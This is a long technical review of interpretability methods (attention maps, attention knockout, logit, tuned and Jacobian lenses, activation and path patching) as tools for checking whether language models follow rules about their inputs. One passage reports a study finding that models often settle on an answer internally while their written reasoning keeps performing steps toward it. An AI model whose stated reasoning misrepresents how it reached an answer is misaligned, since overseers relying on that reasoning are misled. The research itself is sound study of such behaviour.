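Gao and Gao obtained this kind of result when they changed a sentence but left its label unchanged. In Qwen3-4B, patching the unchanged label positions in layers 21 to 29 produced 2.35 of the total effect of 2.87. A model that had memorised which column name goes with "cost" could take its answer directly from the question, and would then pass R1 and fail R2. A model that compares the question with the schema only at the answer position would also fail R2, so the evaluator would have to patch that position, or block attention to the schema words, before concluding that the mechanism is absent.

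## Attention maps and the claim that a model uses a given word

The schema rule is one of a family of rules that require the answer to be based on a given word in the prompt. For a quick check, an evaluator could look at the attention map at the position that produces the answer and pass the example if any head gives the word a large weight there. This check is sound only if a large weight means that the word influenced the answer. Researchers have disputed that assumption since 2019, first in experiments on text classifiers.

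### The dispute over attention as explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studies models in which a recurrent network passes information along a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and an output layer turns the average into a prediction. Each text therefore has one set of attention weights, which is easy to display as a heat map over the words.

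If the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace used the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word. They compared the ranking of words by attention weight with the ranking by gradient, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across about ten datasets for classification, question answering and inference. Agreement was similar, from 0.05 to 0.44, when they instead measured importance by deleting each word in turn and recording the change in output. When they replaced the recurrent network with an encoder that computes each vector from one word alone, the agreement with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

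They also expected that moving the attention to other words would change the prediction. They shuffled the weights of each text 100 times, and the output often barely changed. Then they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was". The model's score was 0.01 both times, but someone reading the second heat map would have explained it differently. The main exception was a model that detected diabetes from hospital discharge notes. When it predicted diabetes, the evidence was in a few telling words, and moving the attention away from them did change the output.

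Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights without changing the rest of the model, although the parts had been trained together. They had also searched separately for each text. Film reviews in the data average 179 words, so for a review of that length the search could adjust 179 numbers to reproduce a single score, which makes its success unsurprising. The weights it found did not come from a model that could have produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that an explanation need not be the only possible one.

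Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention. Setting every attention weight to the same value lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of the news datasets. They dropped both news datasets, since altering weights a model does not need proves little. They also retrained the models from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. It varied a lot for texts without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.

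For a fairer test, they trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions with different attention. With $\hat{y}$ for the predictions, $\alpha$ for the attention weights, and $a$ and $b$ for the new and the original model, the training minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b).$$

The first term measures the distance between the predictions, the second measures the distance between the attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. On film reviews, one such model reached an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with clearly different attention weights. But moving the attention far from the original was harder than the search on single texts had suggested.

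Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the weights carry information about the words. They trained a simple model that processes each word separately and made it average the words using weights taken from elsewhere. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Dataset | Equal weights | Weights from the original model | Weights from the alternative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
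| Anemia | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full film reviews | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original attention picked out words that help even a model without context, so it was not arbitrary. The alternative attention was mostly a poor guide to such words. Yet the model that supplied the alternative weights itself scored 0.905 on full film reviews. It could probably score well while attending to uninformative words because the recurrent network had already spread information from the informative ones across the text.

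Jain and Wallace thus showed that a heat map from such a model does not reliably rank words by influence. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that overwriting weights in a trained model gives only weak evidence against attention as an explanation, and that learned weights do reflect which words are useful. They also confirmed that two whole models can agree on their predictions but differ in their attention, and warned against treating attention as the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model. On rules about one word, the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since neither supports using the word's large weight as grounds for passing an example.

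*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, reports that in another 2019 experiment, by Serrano and Smith, removing words with high attention often had little impact, while removing words with low attention was sometimes catastrophic. Naim and Asher argue in *On explaining with attention matrices* (2024) that the formal arguments against attention are mistaken, but they defend "efficient attention", the part of the attention matrix that affects the output, rather than the raw weights. The original experiments are also limited because they mostly used classifiers with one attention layer. Current language models have dozens of layers with many heads each, so there are more ways for a word's attention weight to differ from its influence on the output.

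### Why a large weight can have a small effect

What a head adds to the residual stream at position $t$ is a weighted sum over the positions it reads from:

$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s} \, f(x_s).$$

Here $A_{t,s}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_s)$ is the value vector at position $s$ after the head's output matrix maps it into the residual stream. The attention map shows only $A_{t,s}$. Suppose a head gives one word a weight of 0.9, and that word's $f(x_s)$ has length 0.1. The word then adds a vector of length 0.09. Another word with a weight of 0.1 and an $f(x_s)$ of length 5 adds a vector of length 0.5, more than five times as long, although its weight on the map is nine times smaller.

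Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed mapping the length of the whole product, $\|A_{t,s} f(x_s)\|$, instead. They applied this to BERT, an early transformer from Google that reads text in both directions, and found that the length of $f(x_s)$ ranged from 0.96 to 12.66 in one head. Earlier researchers had been puzzled that BERT gives large weights to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, even though changing those weights hardly affects its predictions. The new maps offer an explanation, because the separator's vectors tend to be short where its weights are large (a rank correlation of −0.69).

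Norm-based maps also agreed more closely with human annotations than weight-based maps did. In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues paired each English word with the German word that had the highest value on the map. In the best layer, the error rate against the annotations was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with norms. These figures depend on matching each position on the map to the right English word. The position that had just read "a" and was about to produce "student" attended to the German for "a" in early layers and to the German for "student" only in later layers.

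A norm-based map accounts for the size of a contribution but not its direction, and two heads can attend to the same word with opposite effects. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement followed by a prompt to repeat it, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI, gave the false answer for 96% of 10,000 such prompts. The heads that pushed it towards "Google" attended strongly to that word. So did two heads that pushed it towards "Apple" by lowering the score of "Google". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these two heads' attention weights on the false word by five, the model became less likely to write that word, and the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. The same two heads reappear in the name-completion circuit covered later.

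A head's output may also have no effect on the model's answer. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) describes a 32-layer model that adds three-digit numbers. Setting the output of every attention module to zero from layer 17 onwards left its accuracy essentially unchanged, but starting at layer 16 or earlier made it collapse. The attention maps from layer 17 onwards may well show weight on the digits, but the model does not need the output of those heads to add accurately.

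A word's attention weight can also differ from its influence because the word's position soon holds information from other words too. Jain and Wallace suspected this was the cause in their recurrent networks. Their results support this, since attention agreed much better with the gradients in a simple encoder where each vector came from a single word.

### Attention sinks

Many heads put a large weight on the first token, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. A head's weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to move still has to place its weight somewhere. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the first token suits this purpose because every later position can attend to it, while it can never receive information from them. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks keep a model from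 mixing information between positions too much.

An evaluator can disregard a sink if it only absorbs spare attention weight, and the short vectors of BERT's separator are consistent with this. However, *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that removing the dominant dimensions of the sink's key vectors made two models for audio and video perform worse. This does not prove that the answer draws on the sink's content, because the removal also reduced the attention that the sink received. The heads had to spread that weight over other tokens, which could by itself have hurt performance.

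Attention sinks make attention weights unreliable evidence for a rule about a word. The weight on the first word in a text will be large for reasons unrelated to its meaning, and the weight on a later word may look negligible beside the sink's even when that word supplies most of the head's output.

### Blocking the link

Researchers call the link-blocking test from the first section attention knockout. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used it to study how models complete statements such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They tested a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 statements that it completed correctly. In each run they blocked all heads at the last position from reading the subject ("Beats Music") across a window of nine layers in GPT-2 or five in GPT-J. They moved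 the window through the network from run to run.

Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which state the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore receives the relation before the subject. An attention map could not have established this, because it doesn't measure how much the answer's probability would fall if a word were blocked. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) reports a similar drop from blocking the subject in Mamba models, which move information by a different mechanism from the transformer's.

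Knockout tests one route at a time, so it can miss information that takes another. Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at once because, they note, a word's information may have moved to other positions before the blocked layers begin. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) describes such an indirect route. Replacing what the negation word passes to the words that name the possible answers had its largest effect in layers 8 to 11, where it shifted the gap between the answers by 15.1%. Replacing what those answer words pass to the final position had its largest effect in layers 22 to 25, as did replacing what other words in the prompt pass there, and each shifted the gap by 21.9%. An evaluator who blocked only the direct link from "not" to the final position could see little change and wrongly conclude that the model ignores negation.

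The source of information can also be hard to find even when it is clear where the information arrives. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, asked Qwen3.6-27B for the symbol that a table assigns to the language of a passage. Attention brought the identity of the language to the question's position in the middle layers. That information presumably came from the passage, but patching individual stretches of the passage transferred nothing.

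A drop in the answer's probability can also be misleading, because blocking a link before the softmax raises all the remaining weights. In the earlier example with weights of 67%, 24% and 9%, blocking the first position raises the other two to 73% and 27%. Part of the drop may then come from the extra weight on those positions rather than from the missing word. Ortu and colleagues avoided this by changing weights after the softmax, which leaves the others as they were. The usual safeguard is to block comparable links that should not matter. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) asks for such matched controls when switching off whole heads, along with an output measure that can still change and fresh data not used to choose the heads. Its five strongest heads passed that test, but the evidence that they were specific to the task was not robust.

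### Comparing maps with interventions

Several recent studies have measured attention and causal effect in the same model, and the two often differ. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examines a transformer trained on a problem about elliptic curves, whose input is a numbered list of coefficients. The model's heads attended most to coefficients 11 and 13. Patching ranked coefficient 31 first, although it received almost no attention, and coefficient 13 second. Coefficient 11 was not in the top ten. The attention map correctly indicated that prime-numbered positions matter, but it did not reliably show which ones matter most.

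*Progressive Cramming* (2026) finds a similar mismatch across layers. It compresses a text into a few learned vectors from which a language model can reconstruct it. In Llama-3.1-8B, Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B, the late layers had the most attention mass, but blocking attention there had a negligible effect on the reconstruction. Blocking attention in early layers sharply degraded it.

Choosing heads whose attention maps look right does not establish that the model uses what they attend to. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) covers models of gene activity and selects the heads whose attention best matches known links between genes. Replacing these heads' attention weights with equal ones left the model's score unchanged at 0.704. Disabling an MLP in an unrelated layer lowered the score by only 0.005, so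 the score may not be sensitive enough to detect a modest contribution from the heads.

The best evidence in favour of attention maps comes from methods that learn how to interpret the weights. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduces AT2, which takes the attention weights of all heads as inputs and learns from real ablations how much each head should count. It then estimates the effect of removing a source about as well as methods that need far more computation. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) does much the same for regions of an image, with one weight from each of 1,152 heads. Attention weights therefore contain information about influence, but learning to interpret them requires interventions. The image method learns only from examples that the model answered correctly, so its estimates may be less reliable on wrong answers, where a rule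 is most likely to have failed.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence more directly. It multiplies each norm-based weight by the effect of patching its head, so a head with no effect on the answer contributes nothing to the final map. Patching shows that a head affects the answer, but how that effect divides among the words the head attends to is still an assumption. Only blocking the individual links would test it.

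### Using a map to check a rule

An attention map can refute a claim about which tokens a head attends to. Researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* checked this on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. A head's attention map can also refute a rule that names that head and the word it must read, but not a rule that requires only that the answer be based on the word, because a different head may have carried the information.

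Attention maps can also suggest which links to block first. The small SQL model has 64 heads, and each can read from many positions in a long prompt, so starting with the heads that attend to the schema word saves time. But the search should also cover positions with low attention, because an evaluator who tested only high-attention positions in the elliptic-curve model would have missed the most important one.

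An attention map cannot show that the model ignored a word. A word with a small attention weight can still affect the output if its value vector is large, or if much earlier layers copied its information to other positions. The only safe conclusion of this kind is that a position does not use the words after it, because the architecture prevents it from attending to them. A map that shows little attention to an applicant's gender is therefore poor evidence that a loan model does not use it.

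An evaluator can test whether a word affects the answer through any route by blocking all attention from other positions to the word's position, in every head and layer. No information can then leave that position, so if the answer changes more than it does when control words are blocked, it depended on the word. If the answer stays the same, the model may still have used the word, because another part of the prompt can supply the same information. For example, a model that normally copies "price" from the schema might still write it when the schema is blocked if the question also contains "price".

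## The logit lens and the claim that Llama 2 works through English

A word decoded from a middle layer is not necessarily a step in the model's computation, just as a large attention weight is not necessarily evidence of influence. The best-known case where this matters is Meta's Llama 2, which learned from text that was 89.7% English but can answer in many other languages. A popular explanation is that it translates the question into English, works out the answer in English and translates that answer back. Researchers examined this claim first with the logit lens and then with patching, and the two methods support different versions of it.

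### English words in the middle layers

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave Llama 2 prompts with one obvious next word. In the translation task, the prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", for the model to translate. In the repetition task, the model must repeat a Chinese word, and in the cloze task it must supply the word missing from a sentence. They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English equivalents, so the lens gives a probability for both words in a pair, such as "花" and "flower", at every layer. They also ran the tasks in German, French and Russian.

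The three sizes of Llama 2 behaved alike on the translation and cloze tasks. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had a noticeable probability. The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. The table shows the translation results for the largest model, which has 80 layers.

| Layers | Entropy of the lens output | Leading language | Token energy |
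|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | None | About 20% |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English | About 20% |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese | Rises to 30% |

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread, and its maximum for this vocabulary is about 15 bits. Token energy measures how closely the state lines up with the vocabulary's output vectors, on a scale where a typical token's own vector scores 100%.

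The low token energy is the main reason Wendler and colleagues did not conclude that Llama 2 thinks in English. Most of a middle-layer state points in directions that barely affect the lens's scores, and the model can use those directions to store context or the target language. Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers work with abstract concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. English would then be a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

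A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a state that belongs to no language can decode as English. Suppose the residual stream has one direction for the concept of a flower and another that is positive for Chinese and negative for English. In these coordinates, the output vector for "flower" is (0.9, −0.4) and the one for "花" is (0.6, 0.8). A middle-layer state of (10, 0) encodes the concept but no language. Its logits are 9 for "flower" and 6 for "花", which makes the English word about 20 times as likely. If later layers change the state to (10, 5), the logits become 7 and 10, and the Chinese word becomes more likely. The lens output switches from English to Chinese even though no layer wrote anything specific to English.

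The repetition task suggests that tokenisation also contributes. In most languages the probability of the English word still rose first, even though the model only had to copy a word. In Chinese, the probability of the Chinese word rose at the same time as that of the English one or earlier. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker where the language has its own token for the word.

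### Patching language and concept separately

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used patching to test whether the 32-layer Llama 2 7B handles the language of an answer separately from its meaning. They used 200 pairs of translation prompts. In one pair, the first prompt is a request to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the second is a request to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. For each pair, the researchers copied the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt into the second prompt, one layer at a time.

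| Patched layer | Most likely answer | Meaning | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | Lemon | Chinese |
| 12–16 | limone | Lemon | Italian |
| 17–31 | libro | Book | Italian |

A patch at the last layer is certain to produce "libro". Patches at the middle layers are more informative because they produced "limone", which is the answer to neither prompt. They replaced the output language, but the concept still came from the lemon prompt, at a later layer. So at the middle layers, the last position already held the output language but not yet the concept.

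Dumas and colleagues saw two possible explanations. The model might represent a concept independently of language. Alternatively, it might represent "book in German" as a single unit and use a separate translation procedure for each pair of languages. To decide between them, they collected the states at the word for "book" in prompts with five input languages and averaged them. They then put the average in place of the state at the French word for "lemon", from a chosen layer upwards. If each state is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_i$, the average is

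$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(z_C + z_i) = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_i,$$

so the concept survives intact. If concept and language are inseparable, the average is a blend that no translation procedure can handle, and the probability of the Chinese word for "book" should fall. In fact it rose. Averaging over different prompts in the same languages did not produce this rise, so it was not a general benefit of averaging. Five other models showed the same improvement, including Aya 23 8B, whose developers trained it to be multilingual.

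One of the five input languages was Chinese, the language of the answer, so some of the improvement may have come from copying. Dumas and colleagues avoided this overlap in another experiment. They averaged states from prompts that contained no English and patched them into a prompt that asks for a definition in English. The resulting definitions matched reference definitions about as well as, or better than, those the model wrote when asked directly.

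### Which version of the claim survives

These patching results are good evidence that the models use a shared representation for simple concepts in different languages, but they do not show whether that representation is English. If Llama 2 converted each of the five words into the English "book", the five states would share that component, and patching in their average would work just as well. The description of the shared representation as English still comes from the logit lens.

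A more direct test of a pivot through English words would use distinctions that English lacks. German and Italian both have one word for an interior wall ("Wand", "parete") and another for a masonry wall ("Mauer", "muro"). A model that kept only the English word "wall" would have no basis for choosing between the two Italian words.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) defend the stronger claim that models choose the main words of a sentence in a representation space closest to English. They had four models write sentences in other languages and used the logit lens to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared first. In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared first for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, the model with the least multilingual training, and for 41% in Aya 23 35B, the one with the most. Nouns and verbs appeared in English more often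 than grammatical words.

Schut and colleagues also added a vector for a topic, such as animals, to the residual stream. Vectors derived from English sentences brought the topic into non-English text more reliably than vectors derived from the language of that text. They argue that if the models worked in a universal space, vectors from all languages would work about equally well. However, the models learned mostly from English, so English sentences may give cleaner topic vectors. The experiment shows that directions derived from English can influence text in other languages, but not that the model uses those directions without the intervention.

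Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, separate language from content more carefully. They looked for sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and patched the state at the last position from the good run into the bad one. For comparison, they patched in the state from a different sentence and the average state over all the good runs. If the state from a different sentence works equally well, the patch's effect must come from something other than the sentence's content.

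In the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, patches from runs that translated into English had little effect before layer 15. At layer 16 they switched most outputs to English, whichever sentence the state came from. Patches from the right sentence and the wrong one both raised overlap with the English reference translation by 28.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Content began to matter at layer 17, where the gain was 36.1 points with the right sentence and 31.8 with the wrong one. Switches to other languages were less common and mostly took effect at layers 22 to 24. They worked in up to 44% of cases between languages with different scripts, but in only 12% between Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish.

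Qian and Scherrer conclude that the middle layers carry a default English signal, and they found the same order in Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. These states came from runs with an instruction to use English, so the switch alone could reflect a transferred instruction. Instructions to use other languages took effect later and less often, which is better evidence that English has a special role. The order of the steps is still unsettled. In Dumas and colleagues' experiment, Italian took effect before the concept did, but they cite a study of factual recall in which the concept came first.

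The experiments therefore support a modest version of the claim. Several models use representations that are shared across languages and biased towards English, and the strength of that bias depends on training. None of the experiments shows that a model first produces an English word or sentence and then translates it.

### What the tuned and Jacobian lenses correct

The logit lens assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this. A network could rotate its residual stream after one layer and have the next layer undo the rotation. Its answers would stay the same, but the logit lens would show nonsense between the two layers. In practice, each layer adds to the existing stream, which tends to keep the coordinates similar.

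The tuned and Jacobian lenses both convert the state before decoding it. All three lenses fit one formula:

$$\text{lens}_{\ell}(h) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(M_{\ell} h + b_{\ell})\right).$$

| Lens | Conversion | What it corrects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None ($M_\ell$ is the identity, $b_\ell = 0$) | Nothing | Often unreadable in early layers |
| Tuned lens | $M_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ trained to match the model's final output | Differences in coordinates between layers | Can show the final answer before the model has reached it |
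| Jacobian lens | $M_\ell$ is the average effect of a small change at layer $\ell$ on the final states, $b_\ell = 0$ | Differences in coordinates, without training on the final answer | Depends on the texts used for averaging |

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) found that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for some models, such as BLOOM. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens showed nothing interpretable before layer 21, but the tuned lens did. Wendler and colleagues nevertheless chose not to use the tuned lens, because training it on the final Chinese answer could hide an English intermediate.

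The choice of lens can therefore determine which language appears. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026), the logit lens assigns more probability to English in later layers, while the tuned lens favours the languages of the task. This does not show that the tuned lens is right, because the same result would be expected if Wendler and colleagues' objection were correct. The language that appears also depends on training. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applies the logit lens to reasoning models and finds mostly Japanese tokens in one of them from the early layers onwards, even on an English question, and many Chinese tokens in two others.

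The Jacobian lens has a similar problem. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. When they replaced the directions for these words with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed from the Chinese for "big" to the Chinese for "long". They suggest that the model in some sense "thinks in English". But *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) reports that a Jacobian lens's output can depend on the language of the texts used to fit it. When Qwen3.5-9B is given a Chinese question about the capital of the UK, a lens fitted on English texts gives "London" for one of the model's states, and a lens fitted on Chinese texts gives "伦敦" for the same state. The swap shows that Claude uses the directions, but their English labels may come from the lens.

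None of the three lenses can show that a state is not about words. The softmax produces a probability distribution over the vocabulary for any vector, even a random one, so some token always ranks first. In the first 40 layers of the largest Llama 2, the lens's probabilities are close to uniform, but an evaluator who displays only the top tokens would miss this.

### Readable but unused, used but unreadable

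A lens can also correctly identify a word that the model does not use at that point. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, asked Gemma 3 4B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The Jacobian lens showed "Texas" first at "Dallas" and then, from layer 23, at the last token. Swapping the direction for "Texas" with the one for "California" at "Dallas" changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Across 40 such pairs of cities, the swap produced the new state's capital 92% of the time at the city's name, but at most 8% of the time at the last token. In the Dallas example, the swap at the last token made the model answer "California" instead of a capital. The state's name at the last token could affect the output, but the model was not using it to look up the capital.

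The same word can also matter for one task and not for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude different tasks involving a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens about equally often in all of them. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer when they asked for the passage's language or for a famous author in that language. But after the swap, the model still continued the passage in Spanish and still noticed an inserted French sentence. A rule that requires the model to identify the language would pass in every task if it were checked only against the lens output, although the model used that representation in only some of them.

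The lens can also miss something the model is tracking, and this error is at least as serious when testing a rule. In another of their experiments, Claude continued a text with lines of fixed width and broke them at about the right column. It had to track the line's length to do this, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When they asked Claude for the length directly, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer.

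Zahedi and colleagues found a similar gap for ordinary words. In prompts that asked for a word's opposite or its French translation, copying the word's whole state from another prompt changed the answer 80% to 88% of the time, but swapping along the Jacobian lens directions almost never changed it. The state held the word, but at layer 4 the lens ranked it only about 200th at its own position. They attribute this to averaging, because a word with many meanings has no single effect on later text.

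Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, encountered both problems in one medical task. Qwen 2.5 7B read 400 patient cases and flagged 65 of the 144 that described a hazard. Even for those 65, the logit lens ranked words such as "emergency" and "911" around 13,000th on average in the last layer. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, separated hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly. The lens may have missed the hazard because it ranks candidates for the next word, and a reply need not begin with "emergency". The model still failed to flag 79 hazards, so the probe's accuracy does not show that the model used the information.

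### Why agreement between two readouts is not evidence of use

Researchers sometimes validate a lens by comparing it with another way of reading the same state. Li, Yang and colleagues (*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, 2026) studied whether models settle on an answer before their written reasoning reaches it. After each reasoning step, they counted the model as committed if the logit lens gave the correct answer a probability above 30%. They compared this measure with whether the text had already stated the answer, and the two agreed on only 61.9% of steps. In the most common mismatch, the model appeared committed but kept writing out its reasoning.

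Li and colleagues compared the logit lens with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a state into a separate prompt and has the model describe it in words. The two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps at middle depth and 74.7% at the final layer. Li and colleagues call the lens conservative because, at middle depth, it never found a commitment that Patchscopes missed. But a lens that never found any commitment at that depth would produce the same figures if Patchscopes found one on the remaining 24.4% of steps.

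Even perfect agreement between the two methods would not show that the model used the answer at that point, because both start from the same state and can correctly detect information in it that later layers do not use. This happened with "Texas" at the last token, where the logit lens and the Jacobian lens agreed but swapping the state did not lead to a new capital. Patchscopes patches the state into a different prompt, so it tests what the model can extract from the state there, not how the model used it in the original run.

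Li and colleagues acknowledge that lens readings are correlational and add an intervention. With $\hat{d}$ for the output direction of the answer token, they change the state to

$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the part of the state that points towards the answer. They tried $\alpha$ values of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most. With $\alpha = 10$, the state points away from the answer nine times as strongly as it originally pointed towards it, so a changed answer could result from this reversal rather than from the loss of the information.

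Their test of the written reasoning is easier to interpret. They used the lens to help choose steps written after the model appeared committed to an answer, then replaced the text of those steps to test whether the final answer depended on them. Accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points.

### Rules about timing, use and absence

A lens can help check a rule about when an answer becomes readable. Zahedi and colleagues used the logit lens to check whether Gemma's final answer already ranked first at some point in the question, before the model had written any reasoning. It did for 89% of correctly answered factual questions, but for only 7% of puzzles about putting objects in order. The plausible wrong answer they tracked for each factual question ranked first at most 5% of the time, so the lens was not just showing any word of the right kind. They did not test whether the model used the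 early answer.

The result of a timing rule depends on which lens is used. For questions like the one about Dallas, the name of the state became readable at the city's name from about layer 7 with the Jacobian lens and layer 22 with the logit lens. The rule should therefore fix the lens, the texts used to fit it, the required rank and a control word in advance. It should also exclude layers where the lens is unreliable. For example, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose a writing system, restricts its logit lens analysis to the last ten layers and treats the results as evidence of what is decodable. If an answer misses the deadline, that shows only that it was not readable by then, as with the SQL models whose table and column names appeared at the last layer.

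To test a rule that requires the model to use a certain step, the evaluator needs to intervene where that step is supposed to happen. The logit lens can suggest where to intervene and provide the directions for the edit. The evaluator should compare the result with that of a same-sized edit in a random direction, as Zahedi and colleagues did.

A lens cannot show that a forbidden variable is absent. If "female" ranks high in the middle layers of a loan model, the evaluator has good reason to patch that state and see whether the decision changes. If the word never ranks high, the model may still use gender in a form the lens does not decode, as Claude did with the length of a line. A patch that has no effect at one position doesn't prove absence either because, as Qian and Scherrer point out, other positions may carry the signal, or several layers may have to change together.

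## Activation patching on a name-completion circuit in GPT-2

A lens reading can suggest where to patch, but the evaluator still has to choose a replacement value, the run to insert it into and a way to score the result. Researchers have examined these choices most closely on the task of predicting a sentence's indirect object. Given the prompt "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small adds "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Later studies tested the circuit with other forms of patching, and several reached different conclusions about the same heads.

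### The circuit

Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model ranked the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. They propose that the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Seven classes of attention heads carry out these steps.

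| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token Heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction Heads | 4 | Give the same signal, using what the Previous Token Heads copied |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 4 | Carry that signal to the last token and steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
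| Name Movers | 3 | Attend from the last token to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Movers | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup Name Movers | 8 | Take over if the Name Movers stop working |

The S in "S-Inhibition" stands for the subject, "John". The two Negative Name Movers are the heads that lowered the score of the false word in Ortu and colleagues' experiment.

### How path patching found the heads

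Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate heads that write directly to the output from heads that affect it through later heads. The method measures the effect of one head, the sender, on one receiver, such as another head's query or the final residual stream.

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and store the activations from both.
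2. Run the original sentence again. Give the sender its value from the other version and freeze every other head at its original value.
3. Record the value that the receiver would now have.
4. Run the original sentence once more with only the receiver set to that value, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

Step 2 freezes the other heads, so the sender cannot affect the receiver through them. It can still do so through the MLPs, which the procedure recomputes.

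Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's answer. Patching the paths from three late heads to the final residual stream caused a large drop in the logit difference, so they called these heads Name Movers. They then patched paths into the Name Movers' queries, and four heads in earlier layers stood out. Patching all four paths at once made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so they called these four heads S-Inhibition Heads. They repeated this step to find the heads that feed into the S-Inhibition Heads.

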